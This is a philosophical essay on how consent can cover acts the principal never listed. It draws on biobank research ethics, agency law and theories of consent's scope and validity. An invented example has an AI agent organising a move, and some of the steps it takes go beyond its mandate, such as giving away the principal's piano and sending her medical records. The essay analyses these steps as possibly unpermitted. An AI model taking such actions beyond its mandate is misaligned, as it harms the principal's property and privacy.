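# How a principal can consent to actions that cannot be listed in advance

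## What does it mean to consent to actions that cannot be listed?

Open-ended consent is permission for actions that the person giving it has not listed and often could not list. Patients give it to surgical teams, and tissue donors give it to biobanks, which store human samples and health data for use in many research projects. People who sign a power of attorney, a document that lets someone else manage their affairs, give it to the relative or lawyer they name. More recently, people have begun giving it to AI agents. These are software systems, usually built on a large language model, that work out their own steps towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Consent is meant to give people control over what others do to them or for them, and it is not obvious how people can control an act they never thought of.

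The principal is the person who permits another to act for them. The agent is whoever acts for the principal, either a human, such as a surgeon or a solicitor, or an AI. Lawyers use both words more narrowly. *Agency Reasoning* (2018) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, which defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the assent of both. The Restatement also makes the relationship fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. A surgeon is not normally a patient's agent in this legal sense, but the wider usage makes it possible to ask the same questions about the surgeon, the biobank and the solicitor.

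Permissive consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. Dougherty (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, describes it as releasing people from duties. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, explains that a person who consents keeps her rights and makes a limited exception to them, for some people and some acts. Someone who lends a friend her camera still has a right that strangers leave it alone, and she has not lent her car. She also needs no good reason to lend the camera. Manson calls such consent "radically discretionary" because people may give it to secure trust, to impress a boss or on a whim.

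### Scope and validity

An action has someone's morally valid consent only if she actually gave consent, the consent was valid and the action falls within its scope. Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, treats these as separate requirements, the first being the most basic. Consent is valid if it permits anything at all, which depends on the person's competence, freedom and understanding. Its scope is the set of acts it permits.

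Consent can be invalid even when it is clear what it covers. In Manson's example, someone signs a form under threat of death that lets another person take his prize motorbike. The form clearly covers the motorbike, but it permits nothing because he was coerced. In a different case, a competent patient freely agrees to surgery on her ear, and her surgeon operates on her leg. Her consent was valid and would have permitted the ear operation, but it did not cover the leg. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives a milder example in which an owner lets a friend stay in her summer home, and the friend wonders whether he may bring his partner or his dog. The owner clearly consented to the friend's stay, but it is uncertain whether her consent extends to the partner or the dog.

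Specialists, too, confuse scope with validity. Chadha points out that Dougherty's argument in an earlier article on deception and sex was about scope, and cites two later authors who read it as being about validity.

The confusion matters in practice, as the dispute over UK Biobank shows. UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle information from half a million adult volunteers. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, makes two separate complaints about it. The first is that the information for volunteers explained "health research" mainly through disease and treatment, so many may not have understood the range of lawful uses, which calls the validity of their consent into question. The second is that some approved uses, by insurers and by companies that sell genetic tests to consumers, arguably fall outside the biobank's stated purpose, and so would breach the terms of even a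 valid consent. (Both complaints concern ethical consent, since UK Biobank has a different legal basis for processing the data.) If the volunteers' consent was invalid, an ordinary cancer study lacks their permission just as much as an insurer's project does, but if the only fault is one of scope, the cancer study has their permission and the insurer's project does not.

The scope of consent depends on more than the words used to give it. Chadha imagines Penelope, who tells Quintin that he may borrow "this car" and use "this pen", not realising that the pen belongs to Rex. Her words cover both objects, but she can waive only her own rights, and she has none over the pen. Even for things she has the right to permit, philosophers disagree about whether the scope of her consent depends on her intentions, what she manages to communicate, or the evidence of what she meant.

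### Permitting an act and authorising someone to act in one's name

A patient who consents to surgery permits the surgeon to do something to her. A homeowner who instructs an estate agent to sell her house goes further, because the contract the estate agent signs will be her contract. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, distinguishes consent, which gives permission by removing a constraint on what another may do, from authorisation, which transfers a power so that the agent (or "proxy") can do something that counts as the principal's own act. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, give the example of a lawyer who places a client under new obligations by signing a contract for her. Permission alone does not have this effect, so a friend who borrows a car may drive it but has no power to commit its owner to a sale. Leow (2019), in *Understanding Agency*, defines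 legal agency in terms of such powers. On this definition, one person is another's agent if she can exercise one or more of the other's powers.

Authorisation has limits similar to those of permission. Garcia-Godinez argues that a principal cannot authorise what she could not do herself, so a person who does not own a house cannot empower anyone to sell it. Some acts of an authorised agent also do not count as the principal's. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy but leaves the wording open, and the spokesperson uses derogatory language. On Garcia-Godinez's account, the company announced the policy but may not be the author of those words. An open-ended authorisation can therefore cover an act under a general description but not under a detailed one.

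Mistakes also affect different people. A guest who exceeds a permission wrongs the host, and usually no one else is involved. When an agent exceeds an authorisation, a third person has typically relied on the agent's signature, and either that person or the principal may bear the loss. Many jobs need both kinds of grant. The estate agent needs permission to walk through the house with buyers and a power to sign for the owner, and the owner could give one without the other.

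Theorists disagree about what else authorisation involves. The Restatement's definition includes loyalty, but Garcia-Godinez denies that proxy relationships are fiduciary. Garcia-Godinez also holds that authorisation requires an agreement, whereas Leow, in *Clarifying mutual consent's role in agency law*, argues that a principal can confer authority unilaterally, without the agent's consent. The dispute about loyalty matters particularly for open-ended tasks, because an agent whose instructions don't cover a situation has little to guide it except the principal's interests.

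### Why a list may be impossible

Nobody lists every detail of what she consents to. Manson observes that a person who lends her car does not know at which junctions the borrower will turn left, and that the borrower need not call her for permission at each one. Any act has endlessly many features, and even a patient who agrees to a routine blood test does not know most of them. This is usually harmless because she does not care about those features. Unlisted acts become a problem when the principal might well have had a view about them, and there are three common reasons why she could not have listed such acts.

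There may be too many possible courses of action to list. Suppose a house move involves ten decisions, such as which removal firm to hire, which day to move and what to sell, with four options for each. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible courses of action. A principal who read one per second would need about twelve days and nights, and an eleventh such decision would quadruple the total. Approving the forty options separately works only if her opinion of each does not depend on the others, and often it does. She may accept an expensive van only if the flights leave enough money for it, and a late moving date only if the new tenancy also starts late. Principals therefore usually describe a class of acts, such as "move my furniture", without listing its members. The description is short, but it can include acts that the principal would have struck off a full list.

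The acts may depend on events not yet known. According to the framework that governs UK Biobank, "it will be impossible to anticipate all future research uses", so its volunteers consented to research in general, as long as it fits the biobank's purpose. Barn suggests that cost was also a reason, since asking 500,000 people about every new project would have been prohibitively expensive. Conditional instructions can deal with some uncertainty. Chadha discusses a doctor who tells a nurse to change a patient's bandages if the patient is alive in the morning. But the doctor had to think of that possibility first, and every further condition adds another case to the list.

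Finally, the principal may lack the concepts to describe the acts. *When does broad consent expire?* (Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) examines research on induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary cells that scientists have returned to a state from which they can grow into many kinds of tissue. This research increasingly uses samples that donors gave years or decades earlier. A donor who gave a sample before anyone had made such a cell could not have named the research, either to permit it or to exclude it. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (Nogel, 2026) describes a similar problem with genetic data. Researchers can reanalyse a stored genome repeatedly as models and scientific knowledge change, and the resulting inferences may become clinically relevant long after the donation.

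The concepts a principal lacks may already exist in someone else's trade. Garcia-Godinez, drawing on the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, counts lack of expertise among the ordinary reasons for acting through another person. For example, clients hire a lawyer to handle a company merger partly because they could not specify every step themselves.

These obstacles need different remedies. If there are simply too many actions to list, enough patience or a computer could solve the problem. If the future is unknown, the agent can ask once the event has happened, provided there is time. Asking again does little for a principal who lacks the concepts, unless someone also explains the choice to her. Lacking the concepts affects whether her consent is valid as well as what it covers, because a person who could not have described an act may not understand it well enough to permit it.

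### Specific, broad and blanket consent

Research ethics has the most developed names for the alternatives.

Specific consent is consent to one described act, study or use. A donor who gives specific consent to a diabetes study has not agreed to a later dementia study.

Broad consent is consent to a bounded class of future acts, usually under continuing oversight. An ethics committee usually checks whether each new use of stored samples falls within the bounds the donors accepted, as *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains.

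Blanket consent is one-off consent to future acts with few or no limits. Authors differ on whether oversight is part of it.

Because of that last disagreement, the same label can mean different things in different articles. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, blanket consent means unrestricted future use, while broad consent comes with limits (no commercial use, for instance) and safeguards such as committee review or a right to withdraw. *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations*, a survey of the American public, defined blanket consent as consent to any future research project, with a committee to review every one. *‘It is an entrustment’*, an article on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, defines broad consent in nearly the same way, as consent to future research "of any kind at any time", with appropriate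 governance. The limits on the consent and who enforced them are a better guide than the label to what donors agreed to.

### An example: Ana's move

Ana, an invented principal, tells an AI agent: "organise my move from Leeds to Lisbon by 1 June". She gives it her email, her calendar and a spending limit of £4,000. The AI agent then does the following:

1. It books a van for £1,900.
2. It ends her broadband contract, for a fee of £120.
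3. It gives her piano to a charity.
4. It signs a twelve-month lease at €1,100 a month.
5. It sends her medical records to a clinic in Lisbon.
6. It hands part of the job to another AI agent.

Ana named none of these acts.

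## How can consent cover an act the person never thought of?

It is unclear whether Ana permitted any of these acts, because consent seems to depend on what a person has in mind, and she cannot have had in mind an act that never occurred to her. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, treats consent, like belief, as an attitude towards a specific proposition. Such attitudes do not carry over from one description of a thing to another. Someone may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, although they are the same planet. In O'Neill's view, consent likewise does not transfer "even to closely related propositions". Taken strictly, a woman who consents to a van carrying her furniture would not have consented to a diesel van carrying it.

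### Permitting a type of act

Manson begins by distinguishing a type of act from a particular act, or "token". Borrowing a camera is a type of act, and one person borrowing it on a Tuesday afternoon is a particular act, with its own duration and path through space. Suppose the borrower wears a tie with eagles on it when he collects the camera. If the tie had beagles on it instead, he would have performed a different particular act, but the owner's permission would have covered that one too. She permitted a type of act, and any number of particular acts would have counted as instances of it.

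Since nobody knows all the features of a particular act, Manson concludes that all consent is in a sense broad, and that the idea of a "fully informed" consent is nonsense. (He is using "broad" more loosely than research ethicists do, since lending a camera involves no oversight.)

Consent still has limits. Manson compares it to asking a shopkeeper for five red apples. A crate of 100 red apples offers more than 75 million ways to fill that order, and the customer does not know which five she will get, but four apples or five green ones would not fill it. Consent is "open-but-bounded" in the same way. Donors who consent broadly to research have not permitted the biobank to sell their data or pass it to the police. Manson sets aside the further requirements in medical ethics about what donors must know for their consent to be informed.

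The argument shows that ignorance of details cannot by itself defeat consent, but it gives less guidance on which details a person may be ignorant of. The apples are an easy case because the customer stated the number and the colour, whereas "organise my move" has no such clear boundary. Any act also belongs to many types at once. Giving away Ana's piano both clears her flat and disposes of her property, and she may have had only the clearing in mind.

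### The Scottish syringe

In Manson's main example, a patient lets a clinician take her blood. She doesn't know that the syringe comes from Scotland, so she cannot have intended to permit a blood test with a Scottish syringe. Yet the clinician plainly does her no wrong. If consent covered only the features of an act that the person had in mind, it would never make any act permissible.

Part of the difficulty is that "consent" in everyday English can mean agreement as well as permission. Manson argues that a person cannot agree to something in ignorance, so the patient did not agree to a Scottish syringe, but she did permit an act that involved one. A person can also agree to something without giving permission. A man who agrees to cut his neighbour's grass, for example, has not thereby permitted the neighbour to cut it. A principal may therefore be right that she never agreed to some step,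 even though she permitted it.

Manson argues that people can be bound by consent that they would have withheld with better information. In his example, a woman consents to casual sex with a man who wrongly takes it as a sign of commitment and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known, but her ignorance does not void her consent. Manson therefore finds it incomplete to say that the syringe's origin doesn't matter because the patient would have made the same decision had she known about it.

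Manson takes a better answer from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who drew on the idea of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal law often requires. To be guilty, a burglar must know that he is entering someone else's house, but he need not know that the roof is slate, because the roof is not part of what makes his act wrong. On Hurd's approach, a person who consents must likewise know the features that would make the act wrong without her consent. Taking blood would wrong a patient because it intrudes on her body, so she must know that it does so and intend to make an exception for this clinician. She need not know where the syringe was made or what it weighs, because no norm prohibits using objects of a particular origin or weight.

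Her consent then covers any act that would be prohibited without it, that she has the power to permit and that she intends to permit, provided it is done by someone she means to exempt. Hiring the van for Ana's move clearly meets these conditions. Spending her money without permission would wrong her, but she knew that the move would cost money and intended to allow up to £4,000. The colour of the van and the name of the firm are like the origin of the syringe. Giving away the piano is different because it affects her right to keep her property. She intended to have her things moved, and nothing suggests that she intended an exception to that right.

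The test depends on how finely one divides rights. A single right over "property" or "the body" would be too broad, since consent to the ear operation would then cover the leg as well. But if every object and every way of handling it needed its own exception, the principal would again have to think of everything in advance. Hurd identifies the kind of feature that matters, but much of the detail has to come from shared practice.

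People can also make a feature of an act matter when it otherwise would not. Suppose the patient has a phobia of anything Scottish touching her skin and tells the clinician. The clinician then may not use a Scottish syringe, and if she doesn't know where a syringe was made, she must find out before using it. Chadha distinguishes two ways of setting such conditions. The patient might restrict the scope of her consent, so that it covers some syringes and not others, or she might make the consent itself conditional, so that she permits nothing unless the condition holds. If she keeps the phobia to herself, it is much harder to say what she has permitted, and the answer depends on whether the scope of consent follows her intentions or something more public.

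### Intention, communication or evidence

Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021), which shares its title with Manson's chapter, compares three accounts of what fixes scope.

On the mental account, consent is a state of mind, and it covers an act if and only if the person intends to release the other from a duty not to do it. The argument for this account appeals to autonomy, since consent gives people control over their own moral boundaries. Dougherty observes in the chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* that controlling whether one consents has little value without also controlling what one consents to. The chapter also suggests how an intention could cover unlisted acts. The intention divides possible interactions into those the person means to permit and the rest, so there is no need to say, as O'Neill does, that she consents "under a description". *Consent Does Not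 Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the view that consent is just a mental attitude, while accepting that a promise must reach the other person.

On the successful communication account, a person consents only if the recipient understands that she is giving permission. Her consent covers the acts that he correctly interprets her as intending to permit. Proponents argue that she does not really control his behaviour unless he acts because she consented. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum defend the related view that both parties must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change.

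Dougherty prefers the evidential account, on which consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts. Its scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the rule in full. Dougherty calls it the Due Diligence Principle, and it places an act within the scope of consent at a given time if and only if:

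1. the person has given consent and has not revoked it;
2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to that act; and
3. the evidence that the recipient would have after making all the inquiries he ought to make also supports it.

Evidence is "reliable" if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what the recipient knows about the person. Woodard notes that how much evidence is needed depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. The supporting argument is that consent matters because the recipient can appeal to it to justify his behaviour to the person who gave it. He can hardly do so by appealing to thoughts he had no way of knowing.

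Dougherty's main objection to the other two accounts is that both require a matching intention, but a person who is mistaken about the facts can seem to give permission without one. In Woodard's version, the owner of a summer home tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" She believes that he has a golden retriever and privately wants no Labradors in the house, but his dog is a Labrador. It seems clear that he may bring it. Bromwich, in a 2023 review of the book, describes someone who offers to lend her car only because she wrongly thinks it won't start. She has no intention of letting anyone drive it, yet a borrower who accepts the offer seems to have her permission. Dougherty also objects that, on the communication account, a person who leaves a note lending her car has not consented until someone reads it.

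### Two tests

Suppose a host says "make yourself at home" and goes out for the evening. Her guest makes tea, takes a bath and opens an old bottle of wine that the host was saving.

On the mental account, permission depends only on what the host meant. If she meant to give him free use of the house, he may take the bath, even if he feels uneasy about it. If she did not mean to include the wine, he wrongs her by opening it, even if he does so innocently. On the communication account, he must also have understood her. If he takes her phrase as an empty courtesy and has a bath anyway, he lacks permission, even if she meant it. On the evidential account, he should consider the customs of hospitality, how well he knows her and how bad a mistake would be. The tea is clearly permissible, and the bath may depend on how close they are. The wine is doubtful, because an old bottle may well be valuable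 and he could easily message her.

Suppose the patient with the phobia has every opportunity to mention it and stays silent. On the mental account, the clinician who uses a Scottish syringe wrongs her, though perhaps blamelessly. The communication account seems to give the same result, since the clinician takes her to permit something she does not intend to permit. On the evidential account, she has permitted it, because there is no sign of the phobia and no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered it. Manson notes that theorists who treat consent as a public act, like promising, also conclude that the clinician does not wrong her. If someone promises aloud to help clean a car and silently adds "but only if there is a total eclipse today", the silent condition has no effect on the promise. Manson does not think this example settles the dispute.

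The evidential verdict fits better with how people ordinarily give permission. Someone who says yes to a kiss does not add that she means now and not in twenty years. Manson argues that all communication relies on shared assumptions like this one, and that a person who wants something unusual ought to say so. The patient knows about her phobia and could easily mention it.

### Objections to the evidential account

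Ichikawa argues that Dougherty is wrong to let evidence determine what a person has consented to. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. Intuitively, she may have consented, and the doctor should make sure. On Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, however, the evidence is too weak, so the biopsy falls outside her consent. If the doctor then learns more about how she speaks and her grasp of medical terms, and finds that she did understand, the biopsy comes within her consent even though she has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa instead separates a duty not to act without consent from a duty to check when in doubt. On this view, a doctor who fails to check is careless towards the patient, but does not assault her if she did consent.

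The principle may also demand too much of the recipient. Ichikawa imagines a doctor with a foreign degree and a domestic licence who works where many people are xenophobic. Because any patient might object to foreign-trained doctors, the principle would require specific evidence that each patient does not. Without it, an operation would be an assault even on a patient who has no such prejudice. This reverses the verdict on the Scottish syringe, where the patient had to speak up. The only relevant difference is that the clinician there had no reason to suspect the phobia. Dougherty might reply that patients must reasonably accept a licence as settling the matter, but then the result depends on what counts as reasonable.

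Bromwich's main criticism is that the principle offers no guidance when people disagree about what is reasonable, how much the recipient should investigate or how high the stakes are. Dougherty concedes that the principle relies heavily on the notion of reasonable acceptance. Woodard adds that Dougherty lets a person choose whether she consents but not what she consents to, and does not explain the difference. She also thinks that defenders of the mental account can easily answer the mistake cases by accepting that the friend had no permission to bring his Labrador but saying that he was blameless.

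Bromwich argues that the communication account has a better defence than Dougherty allows. If the owner's note about the car falls behind a shelf, the would-be borrower has no good reason to think he may take it, so he could not justify taking it by appealing to her consent. The idea that consent serves to justify behaviour therefore also gives some support to the communication account.

These objections do not favour a single rival, but the lack of guidance is a particular problem for open-ended tasks. Customs about guests and dogs are fairly settled, but an agent with a novel task may have few customs to consult, and the principal may reasonably disagree with it about how much it should have asked.

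### Who bears the cost of a misreading?

Much of this dispute is about who should bear the burden of an honest mistake. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient truly and stably wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life. He may be insincere or wrong about what he wants, in which case Beth would seriously wrong him by operating and might owe him compensation. If she is conscientious, she may refuse, and he will go without an operation he values. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk. This works only if Beth can tell that he has consented, and a signed form could not assure her of that if consent required a hidden intention.

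Bolinger therefore argues that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, even if the person did not intend to consent. Behaviour counts only if it is public knowledge in the community that it communicates consent to the act in question, and if people can generally avoid it without undue burden. Someone who tells a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car for the weekend" cannot complain when the flatmate takes it, even if she spoke without thinking. The recipient must still respect any evidence that she did not mean it, and must look for a clearer signal when a mistake would do serious harm that fell mostly on her.

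On this view, the absent-minded car owner shares responsibility for the mistake because her own words caused it. Good evidence from another source does not shift responsibility in the same way. Bolinger describes a doctor who receives a consent form from a nurse, who says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient never signed. If the doctor operates, she is blameless, but she wrongs the patient and owes compensation.

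Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, agrees that recipients have an interest in avoiding wrongdoing but holds that people can consent without communicating it. If the recipient is not responsive to the other person's decision, Renzo calls the consent "defective". Defective consent removes the main wrong, but the recipient still owes something, such as an apology or an explanation.

Bolinger is mainly concerned with whether someone has consented at all, but the two conditions also help with scope. "Organise my move" publicly communicates permission to hire a van. Few people would take it to communicate permission to give away a piano, so an agent who read it that way would be making a mistake Ana did not induce, and she should not have to bear the loss. The agent could not rely on her silence about the piano either. If silence counted as permission, she could protect herself only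 by foreseeing and forbidding every unwelcome act, which is far too great a burden. Her position differs in this respect from that of the patient with the phobia, who knew exactly what she needed to say.

### When the principal had no intention at all

The patient had a view that she kept to herself, but suppose Ana never thought about what might happen to the piano beyond having it moved. Then she has no hidden wish for anyone to discover.

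On the mental account, Ana's consent can still cover the gift if her intention was general enough. If she meant to permit whatever it took to empty the flat, she may have permitted giving away the piano without ever picturing it. Liberto argues in *Intention and sexual consent* (2017) that people can consent to an act without intending every feature of it, and that they can consent to gambles. Someone who sincerely asks a friend to choose her holiday has permitted a trip she could not have named. But if Ana's intention did not extend to disposing of her belongings, she has not permitted the gift, even if she would have agreed had someone asked her. Ichikawa reports a case of Dougherty's in which a car owner would gladly let others use his property but has never said so, and a stranger breaks into the car and takes it for a joyride. Dougherty holds that the stranger acts without consent. A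 supporter of the mental account could accept this too, since being willing to permit something differs from having decided to permit it.

Under the communication account, the agent's permission extends no further than this. Ana and her agent may share a general understanding that covers unforeseen details, but she cannot have communicated an intention she did not have.

Only the evidential account can place an act within a principal's consent when she had no intention, specific or general, that covered it. It requires evidence for an interpretation of her words, and there can be evidence for a false interpretation. If Ana had emailed a friend to complain that the piano would never fit in the new flat, her agent might reasonably conclude that "organise my move" included getting rid of it. But the evidence has to be about what she intended. An agent who had read all her correspondence and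 could see that she never thought about getting rid of the piano would therefore have less permission than the first, though she gave both the same instruction. The duty to inquire reduces this difference, because the first agent may also have been obliged to ask her, but it does not necessarily remove it.

All three accounts can therefore extend consent to unforeseen acts through something general that the principal intended, conveyed or appeared to intend. Under any of them, an act is not permitted merely because it would be useful to her. The law has a separate rule for unmentioned steps that an agent must take to reach the principal's objective.

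### Rights that belong to other people

Penelope cannot lend Rex's pen, however generously one interprets her words. Manson allows that the power to consent sometimes extends to other people's rights. Parents, for example, can permit medical treatment for their own young children, but not for anyone else's. A person can also lose this power without noticing. In one of his examples, two people jointly own an object and either may sell it. One of them lends it to a friend, unaware that the other has already sold it, so her permission has no effect even though it is clear.

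Even where a person has the power to consent, Renzo points out that consent removes only the wrong of acting without it, so the act may still be wrong for other reasons. An owner can freely lend the family car, but the borrower may still act wrongly by leaving the family without it for several days.

If Ana's sister owns half the piano, she would have a complaint even if Ana had explicitly written "give the piano to charity." Similarly, Ana can give an AI agent access to her email account, but her permission does not release the agent from any duty of confidence owed to people who wrote to her in confidence.

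## How much must a person understand for open-ended consent to be valid?

Even if "organise my move" covers the van, Ana's consent permits nothing unless it is valid, which depends partly on what she understood. Medical ethics sets a high standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent typically counts as informed when a competent patient has received full disclosure, fully understands it and agrees voluntarily. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) lists what doctors conventionally disclose: the nature and purpose of the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. On the strict view, a person must understand all of this to consent validly. Its supporters argue that nobody can autonomously authorise an act without knowing what it is, what it might lead to and what else she could choose.

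Ana falls well short of this standard. She knew why she wanted to move but nothing about the terms of the lease or the other flats on offer. The strict view would void her consent to all six acts, including the van. Her consent would still fail if a supporter applied the standard to the task as a whole. She knows roughly what moving house involves, but the risks of such a broad task include the risks of every step the agent might take, and she doesn't know those. The same reasoning would void most general powers of attorney.

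The strict view also causes problems when someone consents to a single, well-described act. Dougherty starts from evidence that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors and researchers have told them. If valid consent requires understanding, malpractice is widespread, and insisting on understanding would deny people valuable treatment if no feasible reform would ensure it.

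### A shared idea of the permission

Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a person needs to understand very little to give valid consent. She must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. To meet the last requirement, she and the recipient must share an understanding of how the rights between them will change. She does not need to understand the act's purpose or risks.

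In their main example, Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy when his doctor asks, "May I insert a needle into your arm?" He imagines the thin needle used for blood tests. The doctor uses a much wider "gun needle", which he would have refused. For Millum and Bromwich, the result depends on which category of needle each of them took the question to be about:

- If the doctor meant a gun needle and Vincent took her to mean any medical needle, he has permitted the gun needle, even if he had never heard of one.
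- If she meant any medical needle and he took her to mean a hypodermic, he has permitted only the hypodermic.
- If she meant a gun needle and he took her to mean a hypodermic, they failed to communicate and he has permitted nothing.

This account makes a lot of open-ended consent valid, because a principal can permit things she has no specific concept of, as long as they fall under a broader concept that she shares with the agent. Oddly, it also implies that Vincent permits more if his idea of the needle is vague than if it is definite.

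They argue against more demanding views using the case of Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to an experimental injection. His doctor tells him about risks A and B and warns that there may be others. The injection also carries risks C and D, which no scientist has thought of. If Miguel had to understand every fact that affects his interests or would sway his decision, his consent would be invalid, and so would anyone's consent to an experimental drug. One could instead require him to understand only the relevant facts that his doctor knows. His consent would then be invalid if she knew about C and kept it from him, which seems right. But he is equally ignorant of C whether or not she knows about it, so his ignorance cannot explain why his consent is valid in one case and invalid in the other.

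Millum and Bromwich's explanation is that the doctor illegitimately controls Miguel's decision by withholding a fact that she has reason to think would matter to him. If he had already learned about C elsewhere, she would have treated him disrespectfully, but his consent would still be valid. By the same reasoning, an agent who foresees a step that the principal would probably refuse, and keeps quiet to get the job, cannot rely on her consent, though an agent who honestly did not foresee the step can.

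The account's implications are less comfortable in another version of the story, in which Miguel's doctor carefully explains the risks, but a week later he tells her he is sure the injection is safe because she is a doctor. His consent still appears to be valid, because he knew he was agreeing to an injection and she hid nothing. Millum and Bromwich accept that the consent process in medicine also helps patients protect their interests and decide well, and that these aims may require more understanding than validity does.

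### The duty to disclose and the need to understand

Dougherty also separates disclosure from understanding but thinks that validity requires more of both.

The recipient of consent has the duty to disclose, and must put the other person in a good enough position to decide. If she consents because he failed in this duty, he cannot rely on her consent. For example, a surgeon who doesn't mention that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot rely on the consent of a patient who was unwilling to become sterile. The duty covers only what the recipient can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of its dangers, because nobody had discovered them, but a researcher who did so in 2000 would have had that duty.

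Some duties to disclose exist for reasons other than protecting consent, and breaching them does not invalidate it. Dougherty imagines a candidate for office who illegally conceals a donation. His neighbour invites him to dinner, though she would have shunned him had she known. The candidate has wronged the public, but her consent is still valid, so he is not trespassing in her house.

A recipient of consent who has explained things properly has done his duty even if the other person did not understand. Dougherty holds that people who skip terms and conditions of reasonable length are responsible for their own ignorance. Someone who tries to understand and fails can often accept the risk of going ahead anyway. Dougherty argues that a person can accept a risk without knowing what it is, because they can know that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without understanding what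 those side effects are.

This has a limit. Suppose mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a shelter, and a medic who does not speak his language has three options. Pulling him out now carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free him safely later, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing him. Propping up the shelter would crush his foot. Using gestures, the medic can convey only that she proposes to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

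The medic has explained everything she can, but the refugee still does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, so Dougherty concludes that the consent is invalid. The medic must therefore do what is best for the refugee. A thumbs-down might still have counted against moving him, because a refusal can have moral force even when the person understands too little to consent.

On Millum and Bromwich's account, the refugee's consent looks valid, since he knows that the medic wants to move him and she is not controlling his decision. Dougherty's verdict that the consent is invalid is more plausible, because a thumbs-up from someone unaware of an even chance of paralysis is poor evidence that he accepts that risk. Dougherty's account still allows open-ended consent, because the refugee needed to know how badly things could go and what the alternatives were, and a principal can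 know both without a list of acts.

Dougherty is less certain how much a person must understand about the act itself. If someone asks a friend for permission to surprise her and she agrees, she seems to consent without knowing what will happen. One answer is that she has an implicit idea of what counts as a surprise, which would explain why she could complain about a punch. But the surprise might be a touch on a tendon in her forearm that makes her fingers curl, which she had no idea was possible. Perhaps she cannot consent to something she cannot conceive of, and the touch is permissible only because she wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards this second answer but thinks the debate is finely balanced.

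### Deal-breakers

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, rejects the usual reason for informing people, which is that ignorance makes their decisions less autonomous. Taylor's example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and learned from cartoons that raccoons are a few inches long. When he first sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. The decision to call is still entirely his own, because whether he directs his own actions cannot depend on facts about raccoons.

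Deception affects consent differently from an honest mistake. If a doctor lies about a drug's sexual side effects to make a patient take it, she has made his decision for him, whereas the decision is still his if she sincerely believes the same false information.

Taylor argues that ignorance can still prevent consent, because consent depends on the world being as the person assumes. Suppose a woman with a religious objection to cutting the skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat. She made the decision herself, but in Taylor's view she did not consent to the incision. The incision was a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed her decision if she had known it. A deal-breaker can also be a fact about an object's history. Taylor borrows a case from Dougherty's earlier work in which a woman agrees to store a friend's antique skis, unaware that they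 once belonged to Stalin. She is unwilling to store dictators' property, so she has not consented, even if her friend did not know about Stalin either.

Taylor, unlike Dougherty, holds that a person can consent without knowing her alternatives. Someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom she would have preferred, was available has still consented to date Jill.

On this view, Ana can autonomously hand over her move without knowing what it will involve, but her consent fails for any step with a deal-breaking feature she didn't know about. An agent could follow her instructions carefully and still act without her consent because of something neither of them thought of. The rule would also favour the patient who kept quiet about her phobia of Scottish syringes. Taylor, like defenders of the mental account, can say that the clinician is blameless, but that does not help an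 agent decide beforehand what it may do.

Keren and Lev take an intermediate position in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022). As Taylor describes it, they hold that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. The distinction suits open-ended tasks because a principal who realises she can't predict her agent's steps can set a spending limit or ask for updates, while one who wrongly believes she knows them has no reason to. Correcting that mistake may help her more than describing the task at greater length.

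### Why more disclosure may not help

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill question whether fuller information is the right aim. They argue, in a passage quoted by Millum and Bromwich, that informed consent is a way of permitting limited intrusions on one's body, liberty or privacy, and is "certainly not primarily" a way of exercising individual autonomy. If so, how much a person needs to know depends on what she is permitting, not on how much there is to know. Complete disclosure is impossible anyway, since every act has endlessly many features.

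Manson and O'Neill still see benefits in disclosure. A patient who understands little may reasonably infer that his doctor is hiding nothing, and routine consent procedures reassure the public. But Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring successful communication, in which the patient understands whatever the doctor must disclose. On that reading, much of today's medical consent is invalid.

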